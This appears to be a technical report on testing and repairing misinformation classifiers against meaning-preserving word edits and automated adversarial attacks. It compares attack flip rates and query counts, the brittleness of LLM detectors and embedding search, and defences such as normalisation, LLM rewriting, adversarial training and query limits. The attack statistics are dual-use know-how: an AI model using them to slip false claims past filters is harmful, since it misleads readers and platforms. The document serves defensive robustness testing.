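| Classifier | Labels flipped | Average queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99% | 837 |
| BERT | 98% | 2,629 |
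| RoBERTa, also trained on adversarial examples | 100% | 6,491 |

BeamAttack flipped the three classifiers at similar rates, but it needed nearly eight times as many queries to flip RoBERTa as to flip the LSTM. Some of this difference comes from the settings, because the researchers had BeamAttack search more widely against RoBERTa. In fact-checking, the difference reversed despite the wider search, with flips taking an average of 499 queries for RoBERTa and 1,549 for the LSTM. Testers should therefore report queries as well as flips, and use the same search settings for every classifier.

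Across all tasks, most of BeamAttack's successful texts needed only one changed word. One-word edits were most common against the LSTM and least common against RoBERTa, while edits of four or more words followed the opposite order. The expert likewise needed more edits against DistilBERT than against the LSTM. But raters in the 2024 competition rejected most of the BeamAttack flips they checked, so its flip rates are weak evidence of how often a person could succeed without changing the claim.

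None of these comparisons measures transfer, because the attacks searched for new edits against each classifier. They also don't measure the effect of each of the game's seven kinds of edit, because the published flip rates don't separate spelling edits from edits to names or phrases.

### Losses by kind of edit when searching for fact-checks

Magomere and colleagues do separate kinds of edit, but they tested claim matching, which retrieves fact-checks for a claim instead of giving it a label that an edit could flip. A poor result means that an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors to compare them, ranks the right fact-check lower or misses it.

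Their measure is mean average precision over the first 20 results. A claim with one matching fact-check scores 100 if the fact-check comes first, 50 if it comes second, and 0 if it is not in the first 20. The table gives the change in the average score for two smaller, weaker models and two larger ones built on the language model Mistral-7B. Each cell shows the change for the lightest version of the edit, then for the heaviest. For names, the lightest version replaces at most one name and the heaviest replaces all of them.

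| Edit and search task | MiniLM | MPNet | SFR-Embedding-Mistral | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, short fact-checks | -8.2, -13.6 | -8.3, -8.4 | -0.7, -0.5 | +0.7, 0.0 |
| Typos, full articles | -13.6, -17.6 | -9.2, -11.2 | +0.3, -4.2 | -1.4, -3.0 |
| Names, short fact-checks | -2.9, -2.5 | -3.1, -9.8 | -0.8, -1.1 | +0.2, -0.3 |
| Names, full articles | -3.6, -11.3 | -3.6, -3.7 | -1.5, -9.4 | -1.3, -13.0 |

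The larger models lose almost nothing to typos when they search short fact-checks, and much less than the smaller models when they search full articles. They also lose little to replaced names when they search short fact-checks. But when an edit replaces every name and the models search full articles, NV-Embed-v2 loses 13 points, more than either of the smaller models in the table.

Those losses may not all be mistakes, because some name edits, such as "Harvard" for "Oxford", change the claim. To find the true weaknesses, a tester would have to separate the edits that use another name for the same thing from those that name something else.

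The result still matters for a misinformation detector that looks up evidence before it gives a verdict. An edit could stop the detector from finding the relevant fact-check without directly affecting its classifier. When the detector changes its label, the tester should compare the documents it retrieved for the two versions before attributing the change to the classifier.

### Large language models as detectors

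As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of how large language models prompted to detect misinformation respond to hand-made word edits that preserve meaning, though one may exist. The available studies mostly use automated edits or have language models rewrite the text.

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, come closest to the game's units edits. They gave models real claims with evidence and changed the numbers by program, then checked the results by hand. For true claims that should have stayed true, the accuracy of two leading models of 2025 was:

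| Edit | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| Digits written as words ("12" to "twelve") | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| Rounded ("1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars") | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Given as a range ("25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent") | 73.4% | 43.9% |

Writing a number in words made little difference. The small changes in the table are hard to interpret because the percentages imply that the first row includes claims to which the edits did not apply. Rounding and ranges hurt Gemini's performance badly but hardly affected GPT-5's. Rounding and ranges also make a claim less precise, so they would fail a strict test of whether the meaning stayed the same. None of the edits converted a unit, so this test does not show how these models would treat "48 hours" and "2 days".

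Aarnes and Setty also cite a 2025 study by Mamta and Cocarascu as evidence that language models used for fact-checking are brittle when the text changes. Changes to spelling may be less of a problem. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) describes "seemingly surprising robustness" to character changes that break up a model's usual word pieces, though its tests do not focus on misinformation.

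Changes of style can lower accuracy much more. Singh and colleagues asked three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to classify news articles as real or fake. They used versions in which GPT-3.5 had rewritten fake articles in the style of CNN or the *New York Times*, and real ones in the style of a tabloid. On one collection of 1,500 articles, the most damaging set of rewrites lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 86.9% to 37.1%. The worst set brought accuracy below 50% for every model on all three collections, while the models' confidence stayed high. A moderator who reviews only uncertain verdicts would therefore miss many of these errors.

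The models are small by the standards of late 2026, and rewriting a whole article changes far more of the text than the game's players did. Most of the damage came from sensational or emotional wording, while neutral rewrites had little effect on how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. So the results give little reason to expect that replacing "coronavirus" with "covid19" would have a large effect, but a phrase edit that makes a post more sensational might matter.

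Three other tests from 2026 also change more than single words. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* examines changes in emotional tone. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* has a language model rewrite claims with persuasion techniques. In a manual check of rewrites using the 15 techniques the study kept, 90.22% preserved the correct label, though a rewrite can do that and still change the claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* edits the evidence instead of the claim, and finds that subtly misleading changes generally reduce accuracy more than missing or irrelevant evidence does.

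*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) applies much the same strict rule as the rating procedure above, under which an edit fails if any possible evidence would support one version of the claim but not the other. So even changing "20% better" to "20.0001% better" fails. The rule still requires judgement, since the study's guidelines accept changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms", which many readers would see as a weaker claim.

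A prompted language model may give different answers to the same text, so the tester should also submit each unedited tweet several times with the same prompt and settings. If the label changes in 5% of these repeats, a flip rate of 6% after editing is hardly evidence of a weakness. The tester should record the exact model version and prompt, since changing either in effect creates another classifier to test.

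## Repairing the classifier and testing it again

A developer can normalise each text before classifying it, so that "2 days" and "48 hours" are written the same way, or retrain the model to treat the two alike. Either repair can discard information the classifier needs, so a retest has to cover more than the edits that changed its verdict before.

### A remedy for each kind of edit

| Edit kind | Remedy | Main cost |
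|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Spelling correction | Alters new words and names that the dictionary lacks |
| Abbreviations | Expansion from a list | Picks one meaning where a short form has several |
| Tense, singular/plural | Reduction of words to stems | Hides when something happened and how many cases a claim covers |
| Names | One identifier for all names of a thing | Merges names that differ in some claims |
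| Units | Conversion to a standard unit | Makes rough amounts look exact |
| Phrases | Rewriting by a language model | Takes time and money, and may change the claim |

Cegin and colleagues tested none of these remedies on their players' edits, so the drawbacks in the table are inferred from how the methods work. For any of these remedies, the developer also has to normalise the training texts and retrain the classifier. Otherwise the classifier will have no learned weights for the new forms, such as an identifier for a disease.

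Linking names can lower a classifier's measured accuracy even when the repair works. Suppose again that "covid19" is three times as frequent in genuine posts and "coronavirus" three times as frequent in false ones. If the two names are equally common overall, a shared identifier for both would have a naive Bayes weight of 0. Swapping the names would no longer change the score, but the classifier would lose a clue that helped label this dataset. The developer should be willing to give up that clue because it only reflects who wrote the posts.

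Converting text to lower case is the simplest normalisation, and it can completely remove the effect of changing capitals. When Magomere and colleagues put claims entirely in capitals, one embedding model's score for finding short fact-checks fell by 35.4 points on a 100-point scale. The scores of two models that ignore capitals did not fall, though ignoring capitals also removes the difference between "US" and "us".

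### One tweet through the chain

Take an invented tweet, "Doctors say coronavirus survives on masks for 48 hours". An editor using all seven kinds of edit might turn it into "Drs said covid19 stays alvie on a mask for 2 days". The chain changes the edited version as follows:

| Step | Result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Expand abbreviations | Doctors said covid19 stays alvie on a mask for 2 days | In an address, "Dr" means "Drive" |
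| Correct spelling | Doctors said covid19 stays alive on a mask for 2 days | An old dictionary may lead to a change in "covid19" |
| Link names | Doctors said DISEASE1 stays alive on a mask for 2 days | The virus and the disease become one thing |
| Convert units | Doctors said DISEASE1 stays alive on a mask for 48 hours | "2 days" may have been a rough figure |
| Reduce words | doctor say DISEASE1 stay alive on a mask for 48 hour | A past statement looks like a current one |

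The same steps turn the original into "doctor say DISEASE1 survive on mask for 48 hour". Before these steps, the two versions had only "on" and "for" in common. Afterwards, the only differences are that the edited version has "stay alive" instead of "survive" and an extra "a". The last step looks up each word's basic form in a dictionary, because a stemmer would treat "say" and "said" as different words.

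Abbreviations have to be expanded before spelling is corrected, because spelling correction might turn "Drs" into "dry". Reducing words has to come last, because the other steps match whole words.

Real edits can also make the chain fail. An abbreviation list would expand the game's "72h hours" to "72 hours hours", so a word-count model would count "hours" twice. If someone types "now" instead of "not", a corrector that checks one word at a time finds no error.

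The shared identifier is harmless in this tweet, but it would make the true claim that disinfectant labels listed coronavirus before 2020 identical to the false claim that they listed covid19. Giving the model both the original and the normalised text is safer, though the original wording can still affect the verdict.

### Rewriting whole claims

None of these steps changes "stays alive" to "survives". A language model can, while also correcting the spelling and converting the units. But it might drop "Doctors say" and return "Coronavirus survives on masks for 48 hours", which is a different claim. Raters should therefore check a sample of the rewrites, as they do with the edits.

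Magomere and colleagues tested this remedy in claim matching. GPT-4o rewrote each claim in a standard form before a small embedding model, MPNet, searched for the fact-check. They scored the searches by mean average precision over the first 20 results (MAP@20), given here on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim whose only match comes second scores 0.5. If a claim has several matches, the measure calculates the share of results up to and including each match that are themselves matches, then averages those shares. Matches in first and fourth place score (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

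| Set-up | Unedited | Typos | Names replaced | Unseen claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Trained on edited pairs | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned on fact-checks | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Rewriting only | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, with rewriting | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| NV-Embed-v2, no repair | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

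Rewriting alone raised the score on claims with typos from 0.68 to 0.78, enough to close the gap with unedited claims. On the unseen claims, which came from another platform and period, fine-tuning plus rewriting raised the score from 0.53 to 0.62. Small differences in the table mean little because the typo test had only about 190 claims, and two claims moving from unranked to first place would change the score by 0.01.

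The larger model did better without any repairs than MPNet did with all three, and rewriting hardly changed its scores. A developer who has room for a stronger model and can accept its slower speed should test it before building a chain of repairs.

Rewriting adds a delay for every text. GPT-4o also refused to process two claims with sensitive political or religious content, so a filter needs a rule for such refusals, such as classifying the original text. Rewriting also lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 0.90 to 0.85 on one set of unedited claims.

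These results concern search, but Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, tested rewriting with a classifier. They used 6,425 tweets about news events, averaging 21 words, which journalists had labelled as rumours or not. (A rumour can turn out to be true, so this is a related task rather than the same one.) The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that fooled a BERT classifier, for four automated attacks:

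| Defence | Letter changes | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 | 44 | 75 |
| Training on adversarial examples | 51 | 49 | 40 | 63 |
| Training for equal outputs on pairs | 45 | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 19 | 21 | 20 | 35 |
| Averaging over several rewrites | 16 | 16 | 23 | 32 |

Rewriting did far more than either kind of training. In the last row, a language model writes several versions of the tweet, and the system averages the classifier's probabilities for all of them. If N is the number of rewrites, σ² the variance of the probabilities and δ the distance between their expected value and the threshold, Chai and colleagues derive

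P(correct) ≥ 1 - σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

This bound rises with N, but it assumes that the expected value is on the correct side of the threshold and that errors on different rewrites are unrelated. Rewrites of one tweet share many words, so their errors probably are related. For example, rewrites that all keep "covid19" can't cancel out that word's effect. With nine rewrites and σ = δ = 0.2, the formula guarantees 90%. If the probabilities had a correlation of 0.5, the same reasoning would guarantee only 45%.

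### Training on edited texts

For the pair training in the first table, Magomere and colleagues had GPT-4o edit the 1,195 claims in a training set, which gave 11,593 pairs of unedited and edited claims. They also paired different edits of the same claim, such as a typo version with a dialect version, for a total of 70,954 pairs. They then trained a copy of MPNet to minimise the average of

(M(s) - M′(s))² + (M(s) - M′(t))²

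where M is the original model, M′ the copy, and s and t the two versions of a claim. The first term keeps the vector for s where it was, and the second moves the vector for t towards it. This needs no matching fact-checks, whereas the fine-tuning does. It improved the results on edited claims but barely helped with unseen ones (0.525 to 0.539).

Adapting this method to a classifier needs a stricter choice of pairs. Magomere and colleagues include negated claims, and a classifier trained to treat a claim and its negation alike would learn to ignore "not". The classifier version of the method (the third row of Chai and colleagues' table) beat ordinary training on adversarial examples against all four attacks.

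#### The adversarially trained model of 2024

The competition that Przybyła and colleagues organised in 2024 included a RoBERTa classifier trained to resist attacks. The organisers trained it for one pass through the training data, then ran BERT-ATTACK on the training texts, or on only 6,000 of them for biased news. They then trained the model for another pass on the original texts plus the successful adversarial examples. The table compares attacks' BODEGA scores against an ordinary BERT classifier and this RoBERTa model. Lower scores mean an attack did worse.

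| Attack | Propaganda, BERT to RoBERTa | COVID-19 tweets, BERT to RoBERTa | Fact-checking, BERT to RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.68 to 0.62 | 0.72 to 0.72 | 0.80 to 0.80 |
| TurQUaz | 0.46 to 0.20 | 0.57 to 0.41 | 0.74 to 0.71 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.43 to 0.20 | 0.42 to 0.37 | 0.53 to 0.56 |

On propaganda, the strongest attack, OpenFact, lost only a little of its score, while TurQUaz lost more than half. On COVID-19 tweets, OpenFact flipped 99% of RoBERTa's labels, compared with 91% of BERT's, but had to change the texts more to fool RoBERTa. In fact-checking, even BERT-ATTACK did slightly better against RoBERTa than against BERT, although RoBERTa had been trained on BERT-ATTACK's examples.

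The comparison can't show how much the adversarial training contributed, because RoBERTa and BERT also differ in their pretraining and tokenisers, and BERT had five passes through the training data. The tokeniser could explain part of TurQUaz's fall, because that attack splits words and swaps characters. A proper control would be the same RoBERTa model without the adversarial examples. Chai and colleagues made such a comparison with BERT and found modest gains of 4 to 12 percentage points.

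#### Examples from people and from programs

Cegin and colleagues suggest retraining the classifier on the players' texts, but they did not try it. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, trained a BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data included 16,900 examples that people had written to fool an earlier model. They then added machine-made examples and tested the model on two later rounds of human attacks:

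| Training data | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples from the first round | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| With TextFooler examples added | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| With BERT-ATTACK examples added | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| With imitations of the human examples added | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The two word-replacement programs lowered accuracy in the second round and raised it slightly in the third. The imitations, which a language model wrote after training on the human examples, helped much more in both rounds. On hate speech, they helped only a little in later rounds.

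It isn't clear why the imitations worked better. Only 51% of the TextFooler examples still had the correct label, compared with 78% of the imitations. But imitations made by another method also beat both programs, though only 39% of them had correct labels. Sinha and colleagues conclude that label accuracy does not predict which examples will help. Raters should still check the labels in a misinformation classifier's training data, since wrong labels could train it to accept false claims.

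This method would not work with a small collection of human examples. With 100 or 200 to imitate, the model scored lower on the second round than it had without imitations. About 1,000 were enough to improve its score. The game's 80 successful texts are probably more useful for testing than as examples to imitate.

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits more directly, using equal amounts of training data for detectors of sexism and hate speech. Human edits improved results on datasets from other sources more than edits from any single program did, though ChatGPT's came close. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Results on the original datasets fell. The edits were meant to change the correct label, but the programs often changed too little of the text to do so.

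Meaning-preserving edits, such as replacing "coronavirus" with "covid19", teach a misinformation classifier which changes to ignore. It probably also needs training on label-changing edits, such as adding or removing "not", to learn which changes should affect its verdict.

There is some evidence that training helps against attacks it did not include. Chai and colleagues trained a system of five classifiers on letter changes, synonyms and rephrasing. This adversarial training raised the system's accuracy from 81.7% to 85.6% under those attacks, and from 79.3% to 82.9% under a mixed attack that was not in the training. The mixed attack also changes text at several levels, so it may not be very different from the others. *RADAR* (2026) reports initial evidence that such training carries over to an unseen attacker, but with whole fake articles written by a language model. Neither result shows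 that training on name edits would help with unit edits.

### Limiting queries and hiding the score

An operator can also make weaknesses harder to find by limiting access to the classifier. Przybyła and colleagues recommend this because the best attacks in their competition needed hundreds or thousands of queries per text. On the propaganda task, one of the leading attacks averaged about 4,100 queries against BERT and about 10,300 against the adversarially trained RoBERTa.

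People need far fewer queries. The expert in the game averaged between 7 and 16 tries per success, depending on the classifier, and the quickest successes took one or two. A limit of 100 queries per text would therefore stop many programs without affecting this player. Some programs need fewer than that on average, however. TurQUaz flipped all of BERT's fact-checking labels with an average of 71 queries. A limit of five would probably stop most of the expert's successes, but it could also block people who are correcting their own posts.

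A limit also has to count near-identical texts together, because every edit creates a new text.

Hiding the confidence removes the feedback that guided the game's players, including the tiny rises the expert followed against DistilBERT. An editor could still reuse a swap that had worked before, and some automated attacks need only the label. Cegin and colleagues did not test a version of the game without scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

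Neither measure changes the classifier's verdict on any text. People who reword a false claim without trying to evade the filter will still get past it. Chai and colleagues argue that a test should assume the attacker knows how the detector works, a principle borrowed from cryptography. Testers should therefore run the retest with full access to the scores and no query limits.

### The retest

Before the repair begins, the tester should set aside some tweets and some editors, and keep all edits of those tweets and all texts by those editors out of the training data. The hate speech data that Sinha and colleagues used follows part of this rule, since people who wrote none of the training examples wrote half of the test set.

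Such a split needs a larger collection than the game produced. Holding out 14 of the 41 tweets and 6 of the 17 players would leave about 53 of the 125 texts for training and about 15 in which both the tweet and the player are new. The other 57 or so combine a new tweet with a familiar player or a familiar tweet with a new player, so they can serve only as an easier, secondary test.

The tester should then replay the held-out edits to see whether the repair covers weaknesses like the known ones, and run a new session to see whether people can find others. Sinha and colleagues could not measure the second because they collected no new attacks on their retrained models. In the new session, the tester should randomly assign editors to the old or the repaired classifier, because practice could otherwise hide an improvement. Raters should check the meaning of the texts that changed the verdict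 in both groups, without knowing which classifier each text was tested on.

For each kind of edit, the tester should report the average change in the score s from a single edit and the flips in each direction, before and after the repair. To find out whether the benefit of training extends to kinds of edit not in the training data, the developer can leave one kind out, test on it, and repeat for all seven. If the classifier improves on name edits only when the training data contains them, it has learned particular replacements rather than a general tolerance for rewording.

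The retest should also include edits that change the correct label, such as adding "not" to a false claim. A classifier that gives every version of a text the same verdict would pass every test that uses only meaning-preserving edits.

Accuracy on unedited texts should be measured on both the original dataset and posts from another source. Sinha and colleagues' training lowered accuracy on the original tasks. Sen and colleagues' training did too, but their detectors improved on other datasets. A small loss on the original dataset may be acceptable if accuracy rises elsewhere. If accuracy falls on both, the repair has probably removed useful information.

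In a collection like the game's, every edited text is false, so a classifier trained on it could learn to treat misspellings and unusual abbreviations as signs of falsehood and raise false alarms on genuine posts. Adding genuine posts with the same kinds of edit to the training data should reduce this risk.

Even a small rise in false alarms can outweigh the benefit of a repair. Suppose a service receives a million posts, of which 20,000 are false and the rest are genuine, and a tenth of each group contains typos. A repair that catches an extra 20% of the false posts with typos stops 400 more of them, but if it also wrongly flags an extra 1% of the genuine posts with typos, it blocks 980 more genuine posts.

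The tester should therefore collect genuine posts with naturally occurring typos, correct a copy of each, and submit both versions to the old and the repaired classifier. A post that the repaired classifier flags only in its misspelt form is a false alarm caused by the typo. Even if the tester finds none in 300 posts, the true rate of these false alarms could still be as high as about 1%, which is enough to block the 980 posts in the example above.
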